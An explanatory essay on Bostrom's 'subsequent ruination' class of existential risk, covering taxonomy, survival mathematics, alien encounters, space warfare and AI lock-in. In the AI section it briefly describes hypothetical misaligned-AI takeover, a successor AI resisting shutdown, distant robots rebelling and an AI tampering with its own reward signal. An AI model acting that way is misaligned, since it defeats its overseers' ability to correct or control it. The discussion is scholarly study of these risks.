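# Subsequent ruination: Bostrom's class of existential catastrophe after technological maturity

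## What is subsequent ruination, and how does it differ from the other existential risks?

Subsequent ruination is a type of existential catastrophe in which a civilization reaches its full technological powers with a good future ahead of it, and then permanently loses that future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named it in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) as the last of four classes of existential risk. He added it "for completeness" and spent four paragraphs on it. Such events are remote. A typical example is aliens conquering humanity's spacefaring descendants, perhaps millions of years from now. These events still affect the value of the long-run future, because a good future that will probably be lost is worth less than one that will last.

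An existential risk, in Bostrom's sense, is a risk that Earth-originating intelligent life dies out prematurely or permanently loses most of its potential for desirable development. An existential catastrophe is the event itself. "Humanity" here means all intelligent life that originates on Earth, including machines and descendants very unlike *Homo sapiens*. Technological maturity means having capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. Bostrom expects that a mature civilization could settle space with self-replicating probes, redesign its own biology and build superintelligent minds. It need not do any of these things to count as mature, as long as it could do them quickly.

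### The four classes

The classes differ in how far humanity gets and in what condition it arrives.

- Human extinction: humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches maturity. It may lose much of its present capability and never regain it (unrecovered collapse), level off far below maturity (plateauing), or fall and rebuild over and over (recurrent collapse).
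- Flawed realization: humanity reaches maturity in a way that wastes most of the possible value and that nobody can feasibly put right. Either it never puts its powers to good use (unconsummated realization), or it does so at first but is bound to degenerate because of how it reached maturity (ephemeral realization).
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, and later developments permanently ruin them.

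We could tell from the facts alone whether extinction or stagnation had happened. Bostrom points out that identifying flawed realization or subsequent ruination also requires a value judgment. Subsequent ruination requires two such judgments, that the prospects were good at technological maturity and that later events ruined them. Two historians who agreed on every event could therefore disagree about whether subsequent ruination had occurred.

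One can sort a case by asking three questions in order and stopping at the first no: did humanity reach technological maturity, was the setup at that point good, and did something later permanently ruin humanity's prospects? The case is subsequent ruination only if all three answers are yes.

| Case | Maturity reached? | Good setup? | Ruined later? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilization collapses and never recovers | No | – | – | Permanent stagnation |
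| Rich machine civilization without consciousness | Yes | No | – | Flawed realization (unconsummated) |
| Mature civilization bound to splinter into rival factions | Yes | No, though it looks good | – | Flawed realization (ephemeral) |
| Flourishing civilization that aliens conquer millions of years later | Yes | Yes | Yes | Subsequent ruination |
| Civilization that ends with the heat death of the universe after a full history | Yes | Yes | No | None |

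The conquered civilization is a case of subsequent ruination even if the conquerors kill everyone, since "human extinction" in this scheme covers only extinction before maturity. Bostrom counts its history as a catastrophe despite millions of good years because those years would use up almost none of its potential. Nothing travels faster than light, so a newly mature civilization would need billions of years to reach even 1% of the resources it could eventually use. It might also do best to save its energy until the universe is colder and some computations need less of it.

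The heat death of the universe is different because it is a hard physical limit. Bostrom counts an ending of that kind as an "existential success" if humanity has by then realized a reasonably large part of its potential, though he does not say how large. A conquest that came very late, after humanity had realized most of its potential, would be hard to classify.

"Good" also means less here than in ordinary use, since Bostrom glosses it as not dismally and irremediably flawed. A technologically mature dictatorship that its subjects could still feasibly overthrow would qualify, because it is dismal but remediable. If the rulers later closed off every route to reform, the case would count as subsequent ruination on this wording, though few people living there would have described their prospects as good.

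### Where the class came from

Bostrom's earlier classification, in *Existential Risks* (2002), relied more on how the world ends. It distinguished bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. A bang is a relatively sudden disaster that extinguishes intelligent life. In a crunch, human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity, a stage far beyond present human limits. In a shriek, some form of posthumanity arises, but it is a very narrow band of what would be possible and desirable. In a whimper, a posthuman civilization arises and then evolves, gradually and irrevocably, until the things we value have almost completely disappeared.

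Bostrom thought two whimpers had significant probability. The first was evolutionary development that erodes humanity's potential or even its core values. In a related scenario, colonists burn up cosmic resources in a race to settle space. The second was destruction by an extraterrestrial civilization, through conquest or a physics experiment gone wrong. Alien conquest counted as a whimper because a civilization spread across space would take a long time to conquer.

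The 2013 scheme classifies losses by whether they were already built into the way humanity reached maturity, and no longer by speed. Competitive erosion and the colonization race therefore moved to ephemeral realization, since both may follow once humanity has missed its last chance to form a singleton, a world order with one highest-level decision-making agency that can solve global coordination problems. Alien conquest moved to subsequent ruination, where Bostrom also put the threat from simulators, beings who might be running our world on a computer. In 2002 he had classified the shutdown of such a simulation as a bang. Under the later definitions, it would be human extinction if it happened tomorrow and subsequent ruination if it happened after maturity.

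The 2002 paper already gave different practical advice for the two whimpers. Bostrom thought near-term choices might start an erosion that nobody could stop later, so he wanted it taken seriously in long-term strategy. He was content to leave hostile aliens to future generations. The later classes divide the two risks in the same way.

### The border with ephemeral realization

Ephemeral realization and subsequent ruination could look identical for a very long time, because in both cases a mature civilization does well and then declines. The difference is that in ephemeral realization the civilization was doomed from the start, while in subsequent ruination it had good prospects. Most real civilizations would presumably start somewhere between doom and safety. One might have a 40% chance of later ruin and another a 99% chance. Neither is strictly doomed, so if ruin does come, it is unclear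 whether the catastrophe happened at the fall or at the founding.

Bostrom gives no threshold. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, compares several definitions that would supply one. She develops them mainly through cases such as extinction and totalitarian takeover, so applying them to ruin after maturity extends her analysis beyond what she argues.

Greaves's simplest evaluative definition says that an existential catastrophe is an event that actually brings about the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Founding the civilization with a 99% chance of ruin is therefore a catastrophe only if the civilization does fall and the founding brought that about. The fall itself would also be a catastrophe. Greaves sees a difficulty with "brings about". Helping someone across the road might lead, unpredictably, to a permanent dictatorship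 a century later, and it is at least a little strange to call the act of helping an existential catastrophe. The difficulty grows with time, because a fall ten million years after maturity would have countless trivial causes of this sort.

The alternative is to use expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. An event is then a catastrophe if it removes more than some large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. Greaves thinks this fraction is unavoidably vague and that either 90% or 50% is reasonable.

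The effect on the border is easier to see with illustrative numbers. Suppose a future that fulfills its potential is worth 1, a ruined future and immediate extinction are each worth 0, and the expected value just before maturity is 0.8.

- A setup with a 40% chance of ruin is worth 0.6. The founding has cost a quarter of the expected value, which is below either threshold. If ruin comes, the catastrophe is the ruin.
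- A setup with a 99% chance of ruin is worth 0.01. The founding has cost almost 99% of the expected value, so it is a catastrophe on either threshold, even while everyone is still enjoying the results.
- A setup with a 70% chance of ruin is worth 0.3, a loss of 62.5%. The founding is a catastrophe on the 50% threshold and not on the 90% one.

With these numbers, the founding becomes a catastrophe once the chance of ruin passes 60% or 92%, depending on the threshold. These cut-offs also depend on the expected value before maturity. If it had been only 0.1, they would be 95% and 99%. This is a little uncomfortable, because the same setup could count as a catastrophe for a civilization that had high expectations but not for one that had low expectations. Bostrom's own test for a flawed realization avoids this problem by comparing the outcome with what humanity could otherwise have achieved.

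The flourishing civilization with a 99% chance of ruin seems to count as ephemeral realization, even though the definition uses the word "doomed". A case that Greaves calls *Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch* suggests this. A totalitarian regime takes over the world and will very probably last until humanity dies out, but there is around a 1% chance that someone will overthrow it. Greaves holds that the takeover is an existential catastrophe despite this small chance. The flourishing civilization faces the same odds. Life in it is far better for now, but that should make little difference if the good period is short compared with the future at stake. Requiring certain ruin would also leave ephemeral realization nearly empty, since almost nothing about the far future is certain. If the civilization did avoid ruin, its history could be described as an existential catastrophe followed by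 an "existential eucatastrophe", a notion that Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) proposed in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* for events as good as existential catastrophes are bad.

Bostrom's definition refers to potential, not expected value, and Greaves considers three readings of the word. The first is the value of the best future still possible. On this reading, a 99% chance of ruin destroys no potential, and the dictatorship with the escape hatch is not a catastrophe either, so Greaves rejects it. The second is expected value, which leaves the results above unchanged. The third is expected value on the assumption that humanity acts as well as it can. On this reading, a civilization of factions that could make peace, but almost certainly won't, would have lost little at its founding. Greaves rejects this too, because many scenarios, such as splintering, are catastrophes precisely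 because nobody expects people to follow the best course.

However, the probability of ruin is not enough to distinguish subsequent ruination from ephemeral realization. Suppose an invincible alien fleet was already on its way when humanity reached maturity, and no other route to maturity would have made any difference. Ruin was close to certain, even though there was no flaw in how humanity reached maturity. This case seems to belong under subsequent ruination, because ephemeral realization requires that the doom come from the way humanity reached maturity. The version of the expected-value definition that Greaves leans towards gives the same result, because it counts what an event causes and not what it is evidence for, and reaching maturity did not cause the fleet to come.

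She motivates that version with another dictatorship example, *Secret lock-in*, in which advanced AI has made the regime permanent without the population knowing. The catastrophe was the takeover, though discovering the truth later would be terrible news. By the same reasoning, if a civilization learns after ten million years that its institutions were always going to split, the catastrophe happened long before the discovery. Slow ruin can be dated in a similar way. Convergence Analysis, in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, quotes the philosopher Toby Ord as dating a catastrophe with delayed effects to its point of no return. If a mature civilization's values decayed over a long period, the ruination would occur when recovery stopped being realistic, which might be long before anyone noticed.

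One problem with applying the expected-value definition to this class is that it counts only future value. If an accident destroyed a civilization a century before the heat death would have, it would remove all the remaining value, so under a literal reading of the definition it would be an existential catastrophe. In his remark about existential success, Bostrom also considers the civilization's past, and his approach gives a more sensible answer for events this late.

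### Is technological maturity the right yardstick?

All four classes are defined relative to technological maturity, which critics regard as a contested ideal presented as a neutral measure. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) call the outlook behind it the "techno-utopian approach", a combination of transhumanism (there is value in exploring posthuman ways of living), total utilitarianism (the right act maximizes the sum of well-being) and strong longtermism (in some situations we ought to choose whatever is best for the long-run future). On their reading, this approach defines existential catastrophe as failing to reach a stable state of maturity and keep it for as long as physics allows. By that definition, a humanity that lived sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress would have suffered an existential catastrophe, as would a humanity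 wiped out by nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would accept this, and cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, which includes utilitarianism.

In *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, Torres (2015) had argued that there is no fact of the matter about what "potential" means. A transhumanist ties it to becoming posthuman, while an anarcho-primitivist might say that life reaches its full potential when people return to hunting and gathering. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field, Beard and Torres (2024) trace the 2002 classification to the same utilitarian and transhumanist sources.

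If something eventually destroyed the billion-year society, that would not be subsequent ruination, because the society never reached technological maturity. Its members would lose a great deal, but under Bostrom's scheme its history was already a failure.

The objection has less force against cases inside the class. Someone who cares about justice but not about settling galaxies can still agree that a just and mature civilization came to ruin, but they need not agree about how much was lost. Several million good years followed by conquest count as a catastrophe only by comparison with what the civilization could have done over billions more, and on a view that does not add up well-being in this way, several million years might be enough.

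Torres also describes a case in which digital minds copied from a religious extremist exterminate the human race, then colonize the cosmos and live happily. Because these minds are also Earth-originating intelligent life, no existential catastrophe has occurred, at least if one accepts the transhumanist idea of potential. Even if the massacre happened after technological maturity, it would not be subsequent ruination so long as the killers' own future was good enough.

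Bostrom appeals to outlooks other than utilitarianism. He quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who bases ethics in this area on loyalty to the human future as a vast shared project, and he mentions duties to pass on what earlier generations left us. He also argues that, because we may be confused about what is valuable, we should preserve and improve our ability to recognize value and steer towards it. Greater capability widens the options, so on this argument maturity is useful whatever turns out to be good. Cremer and Kemp answer that other moral theories may give reasons to worry about extinction without supporting strong longtermism, and that nobody can preserve valuable options without first judging which ones are valuable. They seem to be right about using maturity as the yardstick, because Adams's view gives a strong reason to prevent the ruin of civilization at any level of technology,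 and so gives maturity no special standing.

### Later typologies

In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) classifies existential catastrophes by the kind of future they lock humanity into: a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilization (unrecoverable collapse), or a civilization with little or no value (unrecoverable dystopia). He has no separate class for ruin after technological maturity, so those cases are divided among the three classes by outcome. If aliens killed everyone in a mature civilization, that would count as extinction. If the civilization's values decayed beyond repair, that would count as unrecoverable dystopia. Unlike Bostrom's scheme, Ord's does not record the stage at which humanity lost its future.

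Two recent typologies omit subsequent ruination. The 2025 review *Extinction of the human species* starts from Bostrom's 2013 definition but lists only extinction, irrecoverable collapse and some "more esoteric dystopian scenarios". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) distinguishes human extinction, irreversible civilizational collapse and permanent human disempowerment, a lasting loss of meaningful influence over where civilization goes. It defines extinction as the disappearance of every living member of *Homo sapiens*. If a mature civilization of artificial descendants flourished for ages after the last biological human died, its eventual ruin would therefore fit none of these three endpoints.

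## How likely is ruin after technological maturity?

We know of no technologically mature civilization, so estimates of this probability rest on a handful of arguments and some guesses. Bostrom wrote that the probability "might be low", and "perhaps extremely low" if humanity gets the setup right. He gave four reasons. A civilization with many self-sustaining space colonies cannot lose everyone to a disaster on one planet. It would have few dangerous technologies left to discover. It would be superintelligent, or have superintelligent advisers, and so could foresee dangers. Finally, on a certain assumption, it would already be able to coordinate globally. These are fairly strong reasons to expect it to survive local disasters, but much weaker reasons to expect it to survive anything that can reach every settlement.

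The figure is also low partly by definition, because Bostrom counts setups that are bound to decline as ephemeral realization instead. Suppose 100 civilizations reach maturity and all seem to be flourishing. Forty have hidden flaws that will bring them down, and three of the other 60 later come to ruin. The probability of subsequent ruination, given a good setup, is 5%, but a civilization that knows only that it seems to be flourishing should put its chance of eventual ruin at 43%.

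### Safety in numbers

Suppose a civilization has ten settlements, each with a 1% chance of failing in any century. If they fail independently, and the survivors resettle any lost site before the next century, the chance that all ten fail in the same century is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. Over a million centuries, the risk adds up to only about 10⁻¹⁴.

If one cause could also destroy all ten settlements together, with a chance of one in a million per century, the chance of surviving a million centuries falls to about 37%, and having a billion settlements instead of ten would not improve it. Settling space would take billions of years, much longer than a million centuries, and the chance of lasting even one billion years at this rate is about 0.005%. For a 90% chance of lasting that long, the civilization would have to reduce the shared risk to about one in 100 million per century.

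Another reason to distrust the 10⁻²⁰ figure is that, as Bostrom points out, when an analysis finds a tiny risk, the chance of a hidden flaw in the analysis may be much larger than that risk. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that the settlements are not independent, and that they would then have a 1% chance per century of all failing together. This alone makes the risk in the first century 10⁻⁸, a trillion times the calculated figure.

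Lasting survival depends on the sum of the hazard rates, where the hazard rate is the probability that catastrophe strikes in a given century if it has not struck before. When the rates are small, the chance of survival is roughly e⁻ᴴ, where H is their sum. If the sum grows without limit, ruin is certain in the end. If it stays finite, the civilization has some chance of lasting indefinitely. A falling hazard rate is therefore not always enough, because it may fall too slowly:

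| Hazard rate in century *t* | Sum over all time | Chance of surviving a million centuries | Chance of surviving forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Infinite | Practically 0 | 0 |
| 1% divided by *t* | Infinite | About 87% | 0 |
| 1% divided by *t*² | About 1.6% | About 98% | About 98% |

A real civilization needs to last only until physics stops it, so the middle row might be good enough.

Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, worked out how fast an entity must copy itself to keep the sum of its extinction risks over all periods finite. If each copy has a probability µ of destruction in each period, then N independent copies are all destroyed in the same period with probability µᴺ. Any fixed number of copies fails eventually, because the same small risk repeats forever. Adding one copy per period is enough, since the sum µ + µ² + µ³ + … is finite.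 Their main result is that the number of copies can grow much more slowly, as the logarithm of time, log*ₐ*(*t*), with a base *a* between 1 and 1/µ. With a larger base, the number of copies grows too slowly to keep the sum finite.

With a 1% risk per copy per century, any base under 100 works. For instance, a civilization could keep one copy for its first nine centuries, two until the end of the 99th, three until the end of the 999th, and so on, adding a copy whenever its age in centuries gains a digit. The risk of losing everything is about 9% in the first stretch, 0.9% in the second and 0.09% in the third. The chance of surviving forever is about 90%, and after a million centuries the civilization would be keeping only seven copies. About nine-tenths of the risk falls in the first nine centuries, so starting with a few more copies would make ruin much less likely.

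This encouraging result requires the copies to fail independently, which Sandberg and Armstrong call a very hard problem in practice. Logarithmic growth is still enough if a fixed fraction of the copies share one fate and the rest are independent. But if a risk to all the copies never falls towards zero, indefinite survival is impossible. Sandberg and Armstrong expect such common risks to dominate in reality. One could come, for example, from an error in the system that detects and replaces lost copies. Physics also limits growth. Because nothing travels faster than light, the number of copies can grow no faster than the cube of time, and the accelerating expansion of the universe eventually stops even that growth. Matter may also be too unstable to store information forever.

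Copying also protects a civilization better against destruction than against change. Ord (2021) notes in *The Edges of Our Universe* that settlements might spread faster than they die while their values drift so far that we would be tempted to say a new civilization had replaced the old one. He thinks it is unclear whether this would generally be for the better. A change for the worse could be subsequent ruination even if every settlement survived.

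### Technology, foresight and coordination

Bostrom compares discovering technologies to drawing balls from an urn. A civilization might eventually draw a black ball, an easy technique that causes enormous harm and that nobody can defend against. At technological maturity the urn is nearly empty, so the risk from further draws should be small. But the civilization still has the technologies it has already discovered. Bostrom argues that if many people hold immense destructive power and there is no defense, civilization cannot last, because a large enough population will include somebody who uses it. Maturity therefore removes most of the risk from new discoveries, but not the risk that somebody uses an existing technology destructively. A civilization that has reached maturity safely has presumably kept this remaining risk under control so far, but it would have to go on doing so while its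 population grew by many orders of magnitude.

Foresight should work well against dangers that develop slowly and visibly, such as an aging star. Bostrom concedes that it does not help if no effective action is available, though he thinks a mature civilization could act against a wide range of risks. It also helps less when there is little warning. Ord shows that an alien civilization expanding towards us at half the speed of light would become visible only after covering half the distance. The warning time would shrink towards zero as its speed approached that of light. A patient civilization, presumably with superintelligent advisers of its own, could even delay all conspicuous activity and stay invisible until it arrived.

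Bostrom's argument about coordination is conditional on the claim that any mature civilization without a singleton is bound to degenerate. If that is true, a civilization that has avoided flawed realization must have a singleton, because it is not bound to degenerate. A singleton can by definition solve global coordination problems. The argument is valid, but it gives no reassurance if the claim is false, because a civilization of many independent powers might then have good prospects without being able to coordinate.

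The conclusion also applies to the moment of maturity, when everyone may still live around one star. Ord describes a later period in which outposts in different galaxies must keep their goals in harmony, while a war or an ideology in one place can still spread to others. Even neighboring groups of galaxies could exchange only hundreds of messages and replies before the expansion of space separated them for good, so governing them together seems difficult.

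This argument is also in some tension with the one from many settlements. Settlements are least exposed to each other's misfortunes when they have little in common, but a singleton gives them common institutions, and a flaw in those institutions could affect every settlement.

### Threats that distance does not remove

Bostrom thought the main source of risk might be intelligent adversaries from outside, either extraterrestrials or simulators. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) estimates when our descendants might meet extraterrestrials. It models "grabby" civilizations, which expand at a common speed, visibly change the regions they occupy and last until another grabby civilization displaces them.

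The researchers estimate the model's three parameters from evidence. They use the number of difficult steps in the evolution of intelligent life to estimate how steeply the chance of a new civilization rises with time, and the date of humanity's arrival to estimate how common such civilizations are. The third parameter is the speed at which the aliens expand, and the absence of visible alien regions suggests that it is more than half the speed of light. If the aliens expanded more slowly, we would probably see some of their regions, whereas fast expanders mostly arrive soon after they become visible. In the model, grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, so any civilization that arises in empty space has to arise early. This would explain why humans appeared so early in the universe's history.

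Hanson and colleagues conclude that we could meet aliens in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. In one scenario, aliens expand at half the speed of light, and the chance that a grabby civilization has appeared in a given place rises as the sixth power of time. The middle half of meeting times falls between about 490 million and 2.2 billion years. In another, aliens expand at three-quarters of the speed of light and the chance rises as the twelfth power of time, which moves that range to about 190 million to 880 million years. There is a 1% chance of a meeting within 19 million years in the first scenario and within 6 million in the second.

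These are the times until our descendants would meet another civilization if they expand too, and such a meeting need not be ruinous. Hanson and colleagues leave open whether civilizations that meet will fight or keep peaceful borders. If each keeps what it holds, they expect a typical grabby civilization to end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Humanity's future would then be smaller than in an empty universe, but it would hardly count as ruin.

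The meeting times are also less certain if aliens are hard to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that expansion by machines might leave only faint signs, so an empty sky would be weaker evidence that nobody is expanding nearby. Hanson and colleagues accept a version of this point, acknowledging that if alien regions look only subtly different from the rest of space, we can't infer how fast they expand from current observations.

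Spreading across space would not protect humanity if we live in a simulation, because whoever was running it could stop it at any time, and every settlement would disappear at once. They might stop it because of something we did or for unrelated reasons. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom reasoned that future computers might run large numbers of detailed simulations of past civilizations. Under some assumptions he considered not too implausible, almost all minds like ours would then be simulated, so we should give significant probability to being simulated ourselves. Nobody can derive a hazard rate from this argument, because it doesn't cover how often simulations are shut down. If the risk exists, humanity has faced it throughout its history.

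Vacuum decay is a hypothetical disaster in which a large enough disturbance tips the vacuum of space, which might be only metastable, into a state of lower energy. Bostrom describes the result as a bubble that would expand at the speed of light and tear apart all matter in its path. He was discussing particle accelerators, and he took some reassurance from the fact that cosmic rays already produce collisions with far higher energy densities than accelerators do. That reassurance may not apply to a mature civilization, which could perform experiments that have no natural counterpart. Hanson and colleagues mention that an alien civilization could also trigger a bubble soon after its birth. Nobody would see the bubble coming, because no signal could arrive before it did.

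The expansion of the universe limits how far a disaster can spread. Ord calculates that, on the standard cosmological model, nothing that leaves Earth today can ever reach galaxies that are now more than 16.5 billion light years away. After about 150 billion years, groups of galaxies that are not bound to each other by gravity will be unable to affect one another, so a disaster in one group will no longer spread to the rest. This includes vacuum decay, because its bubble cannot expand faster than light. Humanity would then have many independent regions, as the argument from many settlements requires.

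Civilization would have to survive until then, though. If a single disaster could destroy everything throughout that period, even a 50% chance of lasting 150 billion years would require a hazard rate of about one in two billion per century. Isolated survivors also couldn't replace lost groups. If humanity were split into 100 million isolated groups, each with a one-in-a-million risk per century, the last would probably fail after about two billion years, while the smallest stars can burn for trillions. So the hazard rate within each group would still have to fall.

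### Does settling space make ruin more likely?

Some writers think spreading through space would increase the danger. The forum user JordanStone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argues that every new settlement is another place where somebody could start a catastrophe that destroys all the others too. Such catastrophes include vacuum decay, self-replicating machines that hunt down life, and a hostile superintelligence. JordanStone thinks the most likely motive would be a wish to end terrible suffering across a galaxy.

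To illustrate, suppose each settlement again has a 1% chance of failing in any century, but also a one-in-a-billion chance of starting a catastrophe that destroys everyone. With N settlements, the total risk per century is about 0.01ᴺ + N × 10⁻⁹. This risk is lowest with five settlements, at about five in a billion. Beyond that, each new settlement adds more risk than it removes. With 100 billion settlements, about one for every star in our galaxy, we should expect around 100 such catastrophes to start every century.

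JordanStone concludes that a catastrophe of this kind is effectively certain, assuming that such catastrophes are possible. The conclusion depends heavily on that assumption, because the risk grows over time only if the catastrophe is possible. If the laws of physics rule out vacuum decay, every attempt to cause it will fail. JordanStone guesses that there is a 50% chance that vacuum decay is possible, which implies at least a 50% chance that it never happens, however many people try to cause it.

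JordanStone makes similar guesses for nine other threats. If we treat all ten as independent, there is a 99.6% chance that at least one is both possible and able to end a galactic civilization. Without self-replicating machines, artificial superintelligence and hostile aliens, the figure falls to about 74%. These are one person's guesses, but they suggest that the risk depends heavily on whether a civilization could defend itself against an intelligent attacker. The near-certainty also assumes that the hazard rate per settlement never falls far enough to avoid ruin. It might fall that far if institutions, perhaps enforced by AI, stopped anyone from trying to cause such a catastrophe.

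A reply in the discussion of *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* suggests that probes moving apart at nearly the speed of light could permanently remove the risk of total extinction, though most of the future's value might still be lost. This would require the expansion of space to carry the probes out of reach, because light otherwise eventually overtakes anything coasting at a lower speed.

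War is the other main worry. In *Why we should think twice about colonizing space*, Torres (2018) concludes that colonizing the universe could make the annihilation of humanity more likely. Torres also argued this in the journal *Futures*, drawing on international relations theory and the study of war. The philosopher John Danaher (2018) reports on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions, that in the *Futures* article Torres considers the prospect of catastrophic conflict serious enough to make any delay in colonization desirable. In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, Cirkovic (2018) calls this "Hobbesian picture" largely flawed. The term refers to Thomas Hobbes, who thought that people without a common ruler live in constant danger of war. Cirkovic worries that such arguments might delay or prevent human flourishing in space.

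The political scientist Daniel Deudney also argues, in *Dark Skies* (2020), that expansion into space increases existential risk. Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, quotes his warning that giant lasers might deliver destructive energy across the inner solar system about as quickly as ballistic missiles cross the Earth. Deudney adds that attacks could not be as quick over the greater distances farther out. Rendall replies that the delay might not matter if the energy still arrived, but wonders whether interstellar beams are feasible. It is also unclear what distant settlements would fight about; Rendall observes that Bolivia and Bhutan, for example, do not go to war with each other. If distance does protect settlements in these ways, the danger Deudney describes would be greatest while humanity was confined to the solar system, which might well be before technological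 maturity.

Star systems may also be easier to defend than to attack. The AI researcher Beren Millidge makes a similar argument about war between galaxies, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026). An invasion fleet can be launched by large installations at home, but the attackers cannot count on finding any at the destination to slow it down. The ships must therefore carry their own braking fuel, and the added mass increases the energy needed for launch. By the relativistic rocket equation, a ship travelling at 90% of the speed of light, with rocket exhaust at 10%, needs about 2.5 million tonnes of ship and fuel at the start of braking for every tonne that comes to rest. The defenders have the resources of a whole galaxy. Rob Wiblin, who presented Millidge's analysis for the organization 80,000 Hours, thinks it bears on whether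 the universe ends up mostly peaceful or mostly violent.

The advantage may be smaller than this calculation suggests. Ord notes that over very long distances the expansion of space slows a ship down, reducing its range by up to half, though this would not help an attacker traveling between neighboring stars. A tiny self-replicating probe would need much less fuel than a fleet, provided it could find undefended matter to build with. An attacker who only wants to destroy a target does not need to brake.

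JordanStone expects offense to win between star systems in the long run, because destructive power has always exceeded the power to defend or build, and vacuum decay would defeat any defense. Much of Millidge's argument could still hold, since a star system could be very hard to capture but fairly easy to destroy. Attackers who wanted territory would then have little to gain from war, but those who wanted only destruction would remain dangerous.

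If defense does prove stronger than attack, it will protect bad settlements as well as good ones. Other settlements would find it very hard to overthrow a distant tyranny or rescue a settlement whose values had decayed. Conquest would be less likely to cause ruin, but decay from within would be harder to reverse.

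## Would advanced AI secure a good future or make it easier to lose?

Advanced AI would probably let institutions, good or bad, last far longer than any in history. It could protect a good civilization from internal decay, or make a bad one impossible to reform. If nobody coordinates the people and machines competing for resources, AI might also speed up a competition that erodes whatever they value. However, most AI catastrophes people worry about today would happen before technological maturity, so they wouldn't count as subsequent ruination.

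### Where AI failures fall in the taxonomy

The best-known danger is a takeover by misaligned AI, AI whose goals differ from those its makers intended. Bostrom's "humanity" includes machines that originate on Earth, so a takeover would be human extinction in his sense if the AI killed everyone before technological maturity and then broke down itself. But the machines might well carry on. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, argues that an AI that disempowered or killed humans would probably build a growing civilization of its own. If that civilization reached maturity and wasted most of the possible value, the takeover would be a flawed realization.

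An AI failure is subsequent ruination only if it destroys the prospects of a mature civilization that was doing well. Successor systems might drift away from the goals of earlier ones, for example, or powers run by different AIs might go to war. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, list several failures that could come this late:

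- War: two benevolent AIs might fight because one cares only about humans and the other about all living things.
- Bugs: a very complex AI has too many possible internal states for anyone to test. It might introduce a fatal error while rewriting its own code, or carry a dormant one from its first programmers.
- Revolt: an AI might build a successor, test it and decide to shut it down, only to find that the successor resists. Robots on distant expeditions might also rebel, since commands from the center would take so long to reach them.
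- Halting: an AI might tamper with its own reward signal and lose interest in everything else, or conclude that its goals are arbitrary and stop.

These failures belong to different classes. A dormant bug that made collapse nearly certain would be a flaw in how humanity reached maturity, so the result would be ephemeral realization. A revolt that came after a long good period and could easily have turned out differently would be subsequent ruination. Failure through self-rewriting is harder to classify. If every rewrite carries the same small risk of a fatal error, an AI that never stops rewriting itself will eventually fail. At technological maturity, though, it would have little left to improve and could perhaps stop.

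Turchin and Denkenberger expect the danger from AI to peak between the first self-improving AI and the moment when one or more AIs gain global power. They expect it to decline afterwards because they think late halting is improbable. This is only partly reassuring, since they count only human extinction and the end of civilization as catastrophes. Their classification leaves out distorted values and lost potential, so it would not cover a case where the machines kept running perfectly while the values behind them decayed.

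### How AI could make institutions last

Rulers have never been able to control the distant future, because they die, their successors disagree with them, and nobody can build an institution that reliably follows its founder's wishes. *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost all human work at least as well as people can, would remove these limits. The paper defines a feature of civilization as locked in once the range of its realistic long-run outcomes has become much narrower. A locked-in society can still change within that range.

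They describe a method that works roughly like this:

1. Store the values in a mind. A written constitution leaves gaps for later readers to fill, but an AGI or an emulated human brain could judge situations that its creators never imagined.
2. Preserve it exactly. Digital error correction repairs damaged data, so a lasting error would be extremely unlikely even over millions or billions of years.
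3. Keep copies in many places. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all.
4. Check for drift. AIs that keep learning might change their goals, so the institution restarts the original version and asks it to judge the AIs now in charge. It can also brief several restored copies in different ways, let them debate, and take a majority vote.
5. Enforce the result. Loyal AIs watch for anyone who is building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power, or trying to settle space beyond the institution's reach.

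Forethought compares the fourth step to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. Having copies of an AI vote works very well against random errors. If 21 copies judge a question independently, and each has a 10% chance of getting it wrong, the majority will be wrong less than once in 700,000 questions. But copies of one original may share its blind spots, and a vote cannot correct a mistake that all of them make. For such cases, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that a cautious institution could keep its AIs away from situations that confuse them. In the extreme, it could forbid any reasoning that might change its values, which would end progress in philosophy.

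They think such an institution could last for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. This assumes that people develop AGI and learn to align it, and that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself. They argue that this is feasible but leave open how likely it is. Three things could still end the lock-in: a more powerful alien civilization, the exhaustion of usable resources, and a universe-scale physical disaster, which standard cosmology does not predict. If they are right, AI could remove most of the internal causes of subsequent ruination, leaving hostile aliens as one of the few serious threats, much as Bostrom thought.

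A central authority also cannot quickly correct a settlement thousands of light years away. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) suggests giving every colonizer a basic desire to obey the singleton's laws, including a law that its descendants must share this desire. As technology improved, the checks on new colonizers would become stricter, and the chance of defection would approach zero. That chance would have to fall quickly, though, because the number of colonizers would keep growing and even one defector might start a rival civilization.

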